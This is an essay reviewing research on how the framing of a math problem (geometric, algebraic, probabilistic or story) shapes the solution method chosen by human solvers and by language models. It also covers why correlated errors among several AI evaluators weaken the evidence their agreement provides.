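# How the wording of a problem affects which solution method language models use

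## What a solution route is and why the wording might decide it

Most mathematical problems have several correct solutions that use different methods. Most can also be stated in several ways, such as a figure, an equation, a game of chance or a story about people, and the choice may affect which method a solver picks. Psychologists have studied this effect in people. It now matters in practice for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because developers and researchers use several models at once to check answers and grade work. If the wording of a problem pushes all the models towards one method, they may all make the mistakes that method is prone to, and their agreement is then weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

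### Models, traces and evaluators

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next (*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, 2026). The software around it picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because of the randomness, the same model can solve the same problem by different methods on different runs, so it makes sense to measure how often it uses each method.

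Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that some training methods optimise only the final answer, so the steps before it can take any form that helps. The trace can therefore mislead readers about a model's method, though it is still the obvious place to look. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 traces that ended in a wrong number on a counting task, and in 434 of them the number did not follow from the visible reasoning. Traces that end in correct answers may be more orderly. Some providers also hide the trace and show only a summary. Claims about a model's method are therefore safest when limited to the method it wrote down.

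An evaluator is a language model that solves, checks or judges an item, usually alongside others. In a typical setup, a test developer asks three models to solve an exam question separately and accepts the answer key if all three answers match it.

### Four ways to ask for the number 32

A solution route is the mathematical method used to reach an answer, as distinct from how the solution is written up. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in the mathematical tools they use, in how they set up the problem, or in the viewpoint they adopt (coordinates rather than classical geometry, for example). Rewriting the line y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0 changes only the notation, so the route stays the same.

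A problem's framing is the kind of language used to state it: geometric, algebraic, probabilistic or verbal. The table gives one statement in each framing, and all four have the answer 32. C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

| Framing | Statement | A likely route | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic | Find the sum of k·C(4,k) for k from 0 to 4. | Replace k·C(4,k) by 4·C(3,k−1) | 4 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 32 |
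| Probabilistic | Toss four fair coins. What is 16 times the expected number of heads? | Add the expected heads coin by coin | 16 × (½ + ½ + ½ + ½) = 32 |
| Verbal | In how many ways can four people form a committee of any size and give it a chair from among its members? | Choose the chair first | 4 × 2³ = 32 |
| Geometric | How many edges does a four-dimensional cube have? | Count the edges at each corner, then halve | 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 |

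The algebraic route uses the identity k·C(n,k) = n·C(n−1,k−1). We can prove it by writing C(n,k) as n!/(k!(n−k)!), cancelling k against k! to get n!/((k−1)!(n−k)!), and taking one factor n out of n!. With n = 4, the identity lets us factor 4 out of the sum, leaving 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8, the number of subsets of a three-element set.

The coin problem can be solved using linearity of expectation, the rule that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. Each of the four tosses contributes half a head on average, so the expected total is 2, and the solver never needs the probability of getting exactly three heads. The factor 16 is the number of equally likely outcomes of four tosses.

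In the committee problem, a solver who picks the chair first has four choices. Each of the other three people is then either on the committee or not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities for the remaining members.

The four-dimensional cube is hard to picture but easy to describe. Its corners are the 16 strings of four digits, each 0 or 1, and an edge joins two strings that differ in exactly one digit, so four edges meet at every corner. Multiplying 16 by 4 gives 64, which counts each edge once from each end, so the cube has half that many edges, or 32.

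A solver doesn't have to take the route in the table. Someone who applies the definition of expected value to the coins multiplies each possible number of heads k by its probability C(4,k)/16 and adds the products. Multiplying that total by 16 gives the algebraic sum. Someone who sorts the committees by size gets the same sum, because there are C(4,k) committees of size k and each has k possible chairs. The University of Notre Dame's *Combinatorial arguments* (2008), a handout for a probability course, proves the identity behind the algebraic route both by cancelling factorials and by choosing the committee and its chair in two different orders. The edges of the cube also match the committees with chairs one for one. If each corner stands for the set of people whose digit is 1, an edge links a committee to the same committee without one member, and that member is the chair.

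*Ways To Count*, a page on the mathematics website Cut the Knot, includes other routes among its six proofs of the general formula, which says that the sum of k·C(n,k) equals n·2ⁿ⁻¹. One proof writes the sum forwards and backwards and adds the two versions, which gives twice the answer. Another differentiates (1 + x)ⁿ and sets x to 1. With numbers this small, a solver may also add 0 + 4 + 12 + 12 + 4 directly.

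A model that always chooses the chair first when it reads about committees may still be able to differentiate (1 + x)⁴ instead. In this report, route availability means whether a model can complete a given route from a given wording when told to use that route. This is separate from how often the model takes the route unprompted.

The four statements form a paraphrase set, which is a group of statements of one problem that differ in wording or framing but keep the mathematics fixed. A strict reader might object that statements this different are no longer one problem. Isomorphic problems have the same mathematical structure but different objects or stories. For example, the committee problem is isomorphic to choosing any number of toppings from a list of four and doubling one of the chosen toppings.

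### Why a model might follow the wording

We can expect wording to affect which method a language model uses because the probability of every token it writes depends on the problem statement. In textbooks, the words "fair coins" and "expected number" tend to appear near linearity of expectation, and "committee" and "chair" near arguments that count one thing in two orders. A model trained on such text could easily use the method that usually appears with the problem's words.

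However, the wording might have little effect. Training that rewards correct final answers does not particularly favour solutions that keep to the terms of the statement. A capable model might turn all four statements into the same sum, or recognise n·2ⁿ⁻¹ at once and write down very little. The mechanism makes a wording effect plausible, but only experiments can show how large it is.

### What several evaluators' agreement is worth

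Suppose three evaluators receive the cube statement and count edges corner by corner. This counts each edge twice, once from each end, but all three forget to halve the total, so they agree on the wrong answer, 64. An evaluator that adds up the five terms of the sum has no halving step to forget, so it would probably disagree and expose the mistake. A solver that takes the chair-first route can make a different mistake. If it wrongly requires at least one ordinary member besides the chair, it gets 4 × 7 = 28. Much of the reason for consulting more than one solver is that different routes fail at different points.

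When evaluators share a route, the cause may be the problem itself. Some problems have one short solution and several long ones, and any competent solver, human or machine, will find the short one. The cause may also be habits that the models share, since their developers train them on much the same textbooks and websites and by similar methods. Or it may be the wording that all the evaluators received. If the wording is responsible, the test developer can give different evaluators different statements of the item. If shared habits are responsible, rewording the item will change little, and the developer needs a solver with a different background, perhaps a person. If the mathematics offers only one practical route, neither step will produce a second one.

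Research on evaluators has focused on whether their errors coincide, and it is now fairly clear that they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when company and architecture differed.

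Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most items even if they make different errors. Their measure takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the largest possible excess. Across 130 models, more capable models were more similar by this measure. The researchers also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and this tendency remained after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy.

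The pattern persists in more recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models which of two responses was better and compared the verdicts with trusted labels. They converted the correlation between judges' errors into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. Its correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5. For a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the correlation was 0.56, so three judges from three companies carried the information of about 1.4. These three were far more accurate than the small models (about 92% against 63% on the same pairs), and their majority vote was the best of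 any panel on that dataset. A panel can be accurate and still add little to its best member.

Unanimous agreement among models is also weaker evidence of a correct answer than one would expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and counted an answer as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

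The causes are much less clear. Kohli attributed only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset to some items being hard for every model. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between leading models barely changed on one dataset and fell slightly on another. A problem can affect the models in ways other than its difficulty, though, since even an easy problem can have a single natural route. Kohli also found about the same dependence under three versions of the judges' prompt. The wording of the items could still be a cause, because the judges read the same items under every version. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists literal reading, unstated conventions and shared training among the possible causes of the errors that judges have in common, but acknowledges that its data cannot separate them.

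These studies give good grounds to distrust simple vote counts, but they are indirect evidence about shared routes. They all compare answers or verdicts, and none records routes. Two models can make the same mistake by different routes, or share a route and both be right every time.

### Accuracy, route and shared response

Much of the literature does not separate three questions about wording: whether it changes how often models are right, whether it changes the route they take, and whether it changes the route in the same way for every model. Answering one does not answer the others. For example, a model could solve the four versions of the 32 problem by four different routes and be correct every time. It could also use the same route throughout and make more mistakes on versions that need longer arithmetic.

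*Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* (Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily questions about accuracy and solution routes can be confused. The researchers gave eleven models 158 school geometry problems, each in classical, coordinate and vector form, and found accuracy gaps of up to 14 percentage points between forms. They scored only the final answers, but took the results to suggest that models rely on heuristics specific to each form rather than on abstract geometric reasoning, which is a claim about routes. That claim may be true, but longer procedures and accumulating algebra errors, which they propose as explanations for the weak vector results, could lower accuracy without any such heuristic.

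Testing whether models respond alike to a change in wording requires at least two models and two wordings. Suppose two invented models, A and B, are each run 100 times on each wording. Given the committee statement, A chooses the chair first in 90 runs and B in 70. Given the algebraic sum, which a solver can also read as a count of committees, A does so in 50 runs and B in 30. Both drop by 40, and a shift that a wording produces in all the models tested is a wording effect. A also chooses the chair first 20 more times than B under each wording. That gap is a difference in model preference, meaning a model's tendency towards a route, relative to other models, averaged over a stated collection of wordings. "Preference" here does not imply that a model wants anything.

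Suppose instead that B had started by choosing the chair 70 times with each statement. The two models would then have the same average, 70, and so the same overall preference across these two wordings, but only A would respond to the change in wording. The part of a model's response that other models do not share is a model-specific wording effect, which statisticians call an interaction. An experimenter who tested only A would see the same fall from 90 to 50 in both cases and could not tell whether other models would have responded the same way.

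## Experiments on people: matched problems that draw out different methods

Psychologists were studying how people solve reworded problems long before language models existed. Some of their experiments use pairs of problems with the same numbers, the same answer and the same two correct methods, but different stories. Solvers write down every calculation, so the experimenter can usually see which method they used.

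### Hotel guests and painting classes

*The nature of quantities influences the representation of arithmetic problems* (Gros, Thibaut and Sander, 2017) reproduces one such pair from Hakem, Sander, Labat and Richard (2005). In the hotel problem, the Richard family has 5 members. They go on holiday with the Roberts family, and there are 14 people at the hotel. The Roberts family then goes on holiday with the Dumas family, which has 3 fewer members than the Richard family. How many people are at the hotel now? In the painting problem, Antoine took painting classes for 5 years and stopped when he was 14. Jean began at the same age as Antoine but took classes for 3 fewer years. How old was Jean when he stopped?

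The longer route takes three steps. In the hotel problem, there are 14 − 5 = 9 people in the Roberts family, 5 − 3 = 2 in the Dumas family, and 9 + 2 = 11 in the new party. In the painting problem, both boys started classes at age 14 − 5 = 9, Jean's course lasted 5 − 3 = 2 years, and he stopped at age 9 + 2 = 11.

The shorter route is a single subtraction, 14 − 3 = 11. The Roberts belong to both hotel parties, so replacing the Richards with a family with three fewer people makes the party smaller by three. Jean started at the same age as Antoine and attended for three fewer years, so he stopped three years younger than Antoine did. If W is the first total, a the first part and d the difference, the longer route is (W − a) + (a − d). The a's cancel and leave W − d, so neither problem requires the 5.

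Hakem and colleagues asked people to use as few operations as possible. Solvers found the single subtraction less than 5% of the time on the hotel problem and more than 60% of the time on the painting problem. The researchers argue that people think of hotel guests as groups to add together, so they work out the size of each group. Ages and years lie along a timeline, where it is easy to see that if two courses start together and one is three years longer, they must end three years apart. Researchers in this field call problems about unordered groups cardinal and problems about positions on a line ordinal.

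Gros and colleagues tested whether the difference extends beyond one pair of stories. They wrote six ordinal problems, about durations, heights and floors of a building, and six cardinal ones, about collections, prices and weights. All twelve had the same number of sentences and gave the numbers in the same order. They randomized the values and the order of the problems. They asked 59 fifth-grade children and 52 adults to solve all twelve with as few operations as possible, to write down every operation and to draw a diagram that would help someone else.

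The children used the one-step route on 39% of the ordinal problems and 8% of the cardinal ones. The adults used it on 46% and 25%. Both groups used it less on the cardinal problems, but the drop was 31 percentage points for the children and 20 for the adults. Experience may weaken the story's effect, but the researchers compared the two groups separately on each kind of problem, which does not establish that the two drops really differ.

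The diagrams give some support to the timeline explanation. Two raters who did not know the hypothesis scored each drawing from −4 (groups and sets only) to +4 (axes and intervals only). The adults' drawings averaged −1.5 for cardinal problems and +0.9 for ordinal ones. The children's scores differed in the same direction but by much less. A later joint analysis of drawings and solutions, *Uncovering the interplay between drawings, mental representations, and arithmetic problem‑solving strategies*, also found a link between the features of a solver's diagram and their choice of method.

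### Teaching the short route and blocking the long one

A child who takes three steps on the hotel problem may not know the one-step solution. Gros, Thibaut and Sander (2015), in *Robustness of semantic encoding effects in a transfer task*, addressed this possibility by teaching children the one-step method. They gave 110 fifth and sixth graders a booklet with two solved examples about durations, both using one step, and printed the examples again beside every test problem. They told the children that a single operation, on the same principle, would solve every other problem in the booklet. In one test problem, a bag of potatoes weighs 5 kg, and the potatoes and a pumpkin together weigh 11 kg. When a bag of carrots replaces the potatoes, the total is 2 kg less. The carrots must weigh 5 − 2 = 3 kg, whatever the pumpkin weighs.

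The children still used the taught method less on weights and prices than on distances and temperatures. When they could reuse the calculation from the examples unchanged, the average score for using it was 0.50 on weights and prices and 0.89 on distances and temperatures. When they had to change both the operation and the quantities, the scores were 0.12 and 0.63. The published standard deviations are larger than scores of 0 and 1 can produce, so I trust the direction of the gap more than its size.

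Both solved examples also concerned durations, which are more like distances and temperatures than like prices. This similarity may explain part of the gap.

More thorough teaching does seem able to change how solvers respond to wording. Gamo, Sander and Richard (2010), in *Transfer of strategy use by semantic recoding in arithmetic problem solving*, trained fourth and fifth graders to compare the two routes and to reinterpret the problems so that the shorter one made sense. Afterwards these pupils chose the alternative route significantly more often on problems unlike those in the training, while a control group made no significant progress.

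In *When masters of abstraction run into a concrete wall*, Gros, Sander and Thibaut (2019) blocked the long route instead. They replaced the first number with a phrase such as "a certain weight", so that solvers could no longer compute W − a but could still compute W − d. Participants saw the correct subtraction and had to decide whether it solved the problem or the problem had no solution. A group of 85 university-educated adults answered correctly on 81% of the ordinal problems and 47% of the cardinal ones. The researchers then tested 25 expert mathematicians who had passed the extremely selective science entrance examination of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. They scored 95% on the ordinal problems and 76% on the cardinal ones. In both groups, correct answers took about seven seconds longer on cardinal problems.

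Gros and colleagues conclude that on cardinal problems many people cannot see that the short route is valid, which goes beyond preferring the long one. If so, the story affects which routes people can see as well as how often they use each one. The ordinal problems contain phrases equivalent to "a certain weight", so although such wording may lead people to answer that information is missing, it cannot easily explain the gap.

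### Repeating the result and testing memory

The cardinal and ordinal experiments come mostly from one group of collaborators, but they have repeated the result many times. *What we count dictates how we count* (Gros, Thibaut and Sander, 2021) reports six experiments with 916 adults in all. Whether a problem was cardinal or ordinal predicted how people sorted the problems, how similar they judged them, which calculation they chose and whether they accepted a solution.

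*Revealing Mental Representations of Arithmetic Word Problems Through False Memories* (Gros, Thibaut and colleagues, 2024) reports three more experiments. The one-step rate was 51% on ordinal problems and 13% on cardinal problems among 127 French-speaking adults online, 60% and 16% among 103 French psychology students, and 56% and 27% among 67 English speakers in the United States. The American participants solved nine problems of each kind. Their one-step rate was between 47% and 67% on every ordinal problem and between 17% and 32% on every cardinal problem, so the difference does not depend on one or two unusual problems.

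After the solving task, the researchers gave participants an unexpected memory test. In one problem, a castle took two years less to build than a palace, and work on both began at the same time. Some people remembered reading that the castle was finished two years earlier, which was not in the text but follows from it. The short route depends on this inference. In the first experiment, 20 of 127 people made this kind of mistake on their ordinal problem, and one made it on the cardinal problem. The mistake occurred in 15 of the 63 ordinal problems that people had solved in one step and in none of the 36 solved in three steps.

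The researchers treat these false memories as evidence of how people pictured the problem. But people took the memory test after solving the problem, so subtracting 3 from 14 could have changed what they remembered.

In the American data, most of the shift between cardinal and ordinal problems was in one direction, but its size varied from person to person. A statistical analysis that allowed each person a different shift fitted clearly better than one that gave everybody the same shift. This variation is the human counterpart of a wording effect that differs between language models.

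### Changing fewer words, or only the notation

The hotel and painting problems have the same mathematical structure, but they differ in their objects as well as their wording. Gros, Thibaut and Sander (2020), in *Semantic congruence in arithmetic*, describe a tighter comparison by Coquin-Viennot and Moreau (2003). A florist prepares 5 roses and 7 tulips for each of 14 candidates at a prize-giving, and pupils must find the total number of flowers. They can add first and then multiply, 14 × (5 + 7) = 168, or multiply twice and then add, 14 × 5 + 14 × 7 = 70 + 98 = 168. Among fifth graders, 44% used the first, factorised method, compared with 68% when the text described each candidate's flowers as a bouquet. The added wording groups the roses with the tulips without changing any quantity.

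Koedinger and Nathan (2004), in *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, kept the calculation fixed and changed how the problem was stated. In one story, Ted multiplies his hourly wage by the 6 hours he worked, adds $66.00 in tips and finds he has earned $81.90, and the solver must find his hourly wage. In a version with words but no story, the solver must find the number that gives 81.9 after multiplying by 6 and adding 66. The symbolic version is x × 6 + 66 = 81.90.

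A student can solve any of the three by working backwards: 81.90 − 66 = 15.90, and 15.90 ÷ 6 = 2.65. The student can also guess a wage, run the calculation forwards and adjust the guess. Schools usually teach a third method, symbol manipulation, in which the student writes an equation and performs the same operation on both sides until x stands alone.

Koedinger and Nathan gave eight problems each to 76 high-school students in one study and 171 in another. Nearly all the students were in a first algebra course. The table shows the methods seen in their written work on problems like Ted's, where the starting value is unknown.

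| Form of the problem | Working backwards | Guess and test | Symbol manipulation | Answer only or unclear | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 50% | 7% | 5% | 26% | 12% |
| Equation in words | 22% | 23% | 11% | 31% | 13% |
| Equation in symbols | 13% | 14% | 22% | 19% | 32% |

The blank answers make the rows hard to compare directly. When their method was recognisable, students worked backwards on about 81% of the stories and 27% of the symbolic equations, and manipulated symbols on about 8% of the stories and 45% of the equations. The form of the problem clearly affected which method students used, but it did not fully determine it, since more than half of the recognisable solutions to symbolic equations used an informal method.

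These may not all be different solution methods. Working backwards and symbol manipulation use the same subtraction and division, so symbol manipulation could be seen as a more formal way of writing out working backwards. Guess and test is clearly a different method, and its share rose from 7% on stories to 23% on equations in words, even though both forms are in plain English.

Students also solved more of the stories (70%) than of the symbolic equations (42%) in the larger study, which included additional problems with no unknown starting value. Working backwards succeeded 69% of the time, guess and test 71% and symbol manipulation 51%. These results don't show that the methods caused the whole difference. Koedinger and Nathan point out that students may have chosen informal methods on easier problems, and the many blank answers suggest that some students could not read the equations at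 all.

### Why a story might change the method

Kintsch and Greeno (1985) proposed that people store templates, called schemas, for familiar kinds of problem. A phrase such as "three less than" brings the comparison template to mind, and the solver fills in the numbers and calculates. The template is the same for marbles and years, so the theory predicts the same method for both, which the cardinal and ordinal results contradict. One could add separate templates for time and for collections, but Gros and colleagues object that the original theory gives no reason why the word "years" should activate the one-step calculation when "pens" does not.

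Schemas also don't easily explain why the size of the numbers affects which method people use. Thevenot and Oakhill (2005) asked adults how many more marbles one person had than two others together. With small numbers, people added the two smaller collections and subtracted the total from the largest. With three-digit numbers, they tended to subtract the smaller collections one at a time. For 636, 345 and 123 marbles, that means computing 636 − 345 = 291 and then 291 − 123 = 168, so the solver doesn't have to hold all three numbers in memory. The wording was the same in both cases, so experiments that measure the effect of wording need to keep the numbers fixed.

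According to Johnson-Laird, Reusser and others, a reader instead builds a mental model, an inner representation with the same structure as the situation in the text. This fits Hudson's (1983) finding that only 25% of kindergarten children could say how many more birds than worms there were, but 96% could say how many birds would not get a worm. The second question describes a situation in which each worm goes to one bird, so a child can count the birds left over. Mental models can also explain why problems about hotels and painting classes lead to different routes. Without a further assumption, they do not predict that lifts, heights and durations will all favour one route while prices, weights and marbles favour another.

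Bassok's theory of semantic alignment provides such an assumption. It holds that people use their knowledge of objects to infer how the objects are related, and then choose a calculation that fits that relation. Bassok, Chase and Martin (1998) asked people to invent problems about given objects. People mostly wrote division problems about tulips and vases, because tulips go into vases, and addition problems about tulips and daffodils, because both are flowers. The theory predicts that people will find a method easy when its calculation matches the everyday relation between the objects and will struggle when it does not.

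Gros and colleagues extended this account into a theory of semantic congruence. They propose that a solver whose first interpretation fails can rebuild it from mathematical knowledge, though this takes time and effort. This predicts the slower correct answers on cardinal problems in the 2019 experiments and explains why Gamo and colleagues' training worked. The theory is probably the best available account of these experiments, but its advantage is easy to overstate because its developers ran many of the experiments and fitted it to older results. It can also accommodate most outcomes, since it allows an everyday interpretation, a rebuilt one and a direct expert one. Its prediction about language is easier to disprove. English speakers tend to describe durations as lengths and Greek speakers as amounts, so the two groups should perform differently on the duration problems.

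### Using the same design on language models

Much of this design would work for language models with little change. An experimenter can choose problems with two known solution methods, write several stories of each kind, vary the numbers independently of the stories, and classify the written calculations. However, the results on people are a poor basis for predicting what the models will do.

One reason is that the human explanations depend on limits that language models may not share. Three small subtractions and additions take a person some effort, and a three-digit number is hard to remember while reading. A current language model can do the arithmetic either way and look back at the whole problem. It might use the short method on every problem, or always write out all three steps because textbook solutions tend to.

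Koedinger and Nathan argue that the relative difficulty of stories and equations also depends on how much practice students have had with each. They expect a smaller gap or none in countries such as Russia and Singapore, where children meet algebraic letters earlier. Language models are trained on vast numbers of equations, so the pattern found in American classrooms could disappear or reverse for them. Bassok and colleagues found that most division problems in mathematics textbooks involve pairs like tulips and vases. A language model could learn to associate such pairs with division from text alone. If it then used different methods for the hotel and painting-class problems, as people do, that would not be evidence that it represents time as a line.

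The instructions also limit the comparison. In most of the cardinal and ordinal experiments, participants were asked to use as few operations as possible, so the results show whether people could find the short solution when looking for it. A language model may behave differently without that instruction, so an experiment on the method it usually uses should leave the instruction out. The experiment should also use new stories, because the original problems and their short solutions are online and may be in the training data.

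The human experiments sampled dozens or hundreds of people, enough to estimate how much individuals vary in their response to a story. Three language models are too few for a comparable estimate, because repeated runs measure how consistently those three respond and don't show how another model would respond.

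## Experiments on language models: accuracy when the same problem is restated

Many researchers have reworded problems for language models, but most record only whether the final answer is right. A program can mark thousands of answers in minutes, whereas identifying the method a model used requires reading its solution. The experiments leave little doubt that restating a problem can change how often a model solves it, usually by a few percentage points and sometimes by much more. Several researchers also draw conclusions about how the models reason, but their data support these less well.

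### The same geometry in three forms

The geometry experiment by Jawandhia and colleagues comes closest to a test of framing. It uses 158 problems from Indian school textbooks, each written in three forms. The classical, or Euclidean, form describes lengths, angles and shapes in words. The coordinate form places points on a pair of axes, and the vector form uses arrows with a length and a direction. For instance, a classical problem might ask for the area of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12. The coordinate form would place the corners at (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 12). The vector form would give the sides from corner A as AB = 5i and AC = 12j, where i and j are arrows of length 1 along the two axes. The area is 30 in all three forms.

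Each of the eleven models answered every statement once. Nine did best on the classical form, and eight did worst on the vector form. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap, with 60% on classical statements and 46% on vector ones. GPT-5.2 scored 56% and 49%, while Gemma 2 9B's scores on the three forms were within 2 points of each other. Claude Haiku solved 25 problems in classical but not vector form and 4 in vector but not classical form, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The same comparison showed a statistically significant difference for six of the eleven models.

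The researchers also wanted to know how often a model solves a problem in every form. They call this share Invariance@3:

Invariance@3 = (1/N) × Σ c(classical) × c(coordinate) × c(vector)

Here N is the number of problems, the sum runs over all of them, and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The product is 1 only if the model gets all three forms of a problem right, so the measure can never exceed the model's accuracy on its weakest form. GPT-OSS 20B scored highest, at 0.665, and no other model scored above 0.47. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.044, or 7 problems out of 158. Claude Haiku solved 94 problems in classical form, but only 63 of them in all three forms.

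A model can score low even if the form of a problem makes no difference. If it had an independent 80% chance of getting each of the three statements right, its score for getting all three right would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. Attempts at the same problem are not independent, so chance lowers the score by less than this, but estimating how much would require several runs of each statement.

Across all the models, models failed only the vector form of a problem in 97 cases, only the coordinate form in 57, and only the classical form in 35. Random slips should affect the three forms about equally, so they probably don't fully explain the difference.

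Vector statements are also longer and contain more symbols, which could make them harder to read. The researchers tested this with a logistic regression, which estimates how each of several features affects the odds of a correct answer. After they controlled for statement length and symbol density, the form of the problem still made a significant difference for eight of the eleven models.

The regression did not control for the amount of calculation. With the classical statement, a solver computes ½ × 5 × 12. The general vector method, by the researchers' count, takes six subtractions to find two sides as vectors, nine operations to find their cross product (a vector whose length is twice the triangle's area), and then three squares and a square root. This gives a solver many more chances to make a mistake. However, a solver who notices that the two vectors are perpendicular can still use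 half the base times the height.

Some of the models clearly stayed with vectors. The failures the researchers describe include cross products with arithmetic mistakes and solutions that state the right vector formula but get a sign wrong when expanding it. These are only examples, and the researchers did not count how many solutions used vectors, or how many of the correct ones did.

### Telling the models to convert first

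If models do badly on vector statements because they keep working in vectors, telling them to translate the problem first should help. Jawandhia and colleagues tested this on six of the models using convert-then-solve prompting, in which the model rewrites a coordinate or vector problem in classical form and then solves the rewritten version.

| Model | Classical, direct | Classical, convert-then-solve | Vector, direct | Vector, convert-then-solve |
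|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 95% | 45% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 94% | 46% | 96% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 45% | 91% | 35% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32% | 77% | 23% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77% | 87% | 72% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 23% | 13% | 16% |

Gemini gained 52 points on vector problems, and DeepSeek and Qwen gained slightly more. The researchers conclude that the direct failures came from sensitivity to the problems' form rather than an inability to solve them, except for Llama, which hardly improved.

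The result fits the idea that models work on a problem in the terms in which it is stated. If a model already translated vector problems unprompted, an instruction to translate would help it little. The high scores also suggest that most of these models can use a classical method to solve a problem stated in vectors.

The classical columns weaken this interpretation. Classical problems need no conversion, yet Gemini's accuracy on them rose by 37 points and DeepSeek's by 46. Something other than the change of form must have helped, such as a second pass over the problem, longer working or different instructions about the output. Subtracting each model's classical gain from its vector gain leaves 16 points for Claude Haiku, 15 for Gemini, 10 for Qwen, 7 for DeepSeek, 4 for GPT-OSS and 1 for Llama. This subtraction is crude, because scores near 100% have little room to rise, but it suggests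 that conversion accounts for a minor part of the 52 points.

Other results also suggest that the direct test measured more than skill at geometry. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, beat the company's much stronger GPT-5.2 by more than 20 points on every form. The direct prompt required a strictly formatted reply, which may have lowered some models' scores.

A better control would be to ask the models to restate each vector problem in vector terms and then solve it. If that raised accuracy as much as conversion did, the conversion could not be the reason for the improvement. The researchers would also need to know which methods the models used before and after the instruction. Without that information, the experiment does not show that the models stay with vectors, though this is a reasonable guess.

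### Stories, equations in words and equations in symbols

Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, tested five models on 85 school algebra problems, using the three forms that Koedinger and Nathan had given to algebra students. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B. In one story, George rides out of town on a bus at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3 miles per hour. The whole trip takes six hours, and the question is how far he went. The symbolic version is x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6, and the third version puts that equation into words.

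In one condition, the models had to give the final answer without any working. In the other, they had to write a Python program, which the researchers ran. For each model and condition, the researchers calculated the gap between the model's accuracy on its best form and its accuracy on its worst.

Accuracy varied with the form of the problem in both conditions, but Nath and colleagues describe the gaps as modest. Writing code did not reliably narrow the gaps, and it widened Llama's. Accuracy also fell when the researchers kept the story and changed only its numbers, so some of the models' instability was unrelated to form.

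The study's significance tests compare answering directly with writing code within each form of the problem, so they do not test the effect of the form itself. They detected a difference on stories and symbolic equations, but not on equations in words. The effect sizes were 0.073, 0.058 and 0.032 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. If both conditions had about the same number of answers, these correspond to differences in accuracy of at most 7, 6 and 3 percentage points. The statistics imply about 2,500 answers per form, roughly three times what 85 problems, five models and two conditions would produce. If the extra answers are repeats of the same problems, the tests overstate how certain the differences are.

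George's trip shows why a difference in accuracy between these forms would be hard to interpret. In the symbolic version, 1/20 + 1/3 = 23/60, so x = 360/23, or about 15.7 miles. A solver who starts from the story must first set up the equation and decide whether "how far" means one way or there and back, while in the symbolic version x is already defined as the one-way distance.

The story also suggests a second method. George covers the same distance in both directions, so the times are in the ratio 3 to 20, and he spends 20/23 of the six hours walking. At 3 miles per hour, he walks 3 × 6 × 20/23 = 360/23 miles, the same answer again. This method is much harder to spot in the equation, where the two speeds appear only as fractions to add. A model's accuracy on the story and the equation could therefore differ because of how it reads the question, sets up the equation, does the arithmetic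 or chooses a method.

We can't tell these causes apart from answers without working, but we might be able to from programs. A program that first calculates the walking time uses a different method from one that adds the two fractions. Nath and colleagues report whether the programs ran and gave the right answer, but not which method they used. The code condition may also have changed the methods, because programs could not import libraries and so could not use ready-made equation solvers. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures in this condition were breaches of the required output format, so its accuracy there depends heavily on how well it followed instructions.

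### The best of many rewrites

*Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect in this literature. The study tested eight models on 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming, which a language model rewrote in three ways. Decomposition lists the subgoals a solver must reach. Typed reformulation presents the problem as a different kind of task, such as a check or an optimisation. Concept reduction removes the story in three stages, ending with a nearly symbolic statement. Every rewrite had to keep the meaning and the answer, but it could suggest a different solution method.

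The models solved 56.0% of the original problems on average. The figure rose to 83.6% when the researchers counted a problem as solved if the original or any of its rewrites led to a correct answer. They call this 27.6-point gain an oracle result because achieving it would require knowing in advance which version would succeed.

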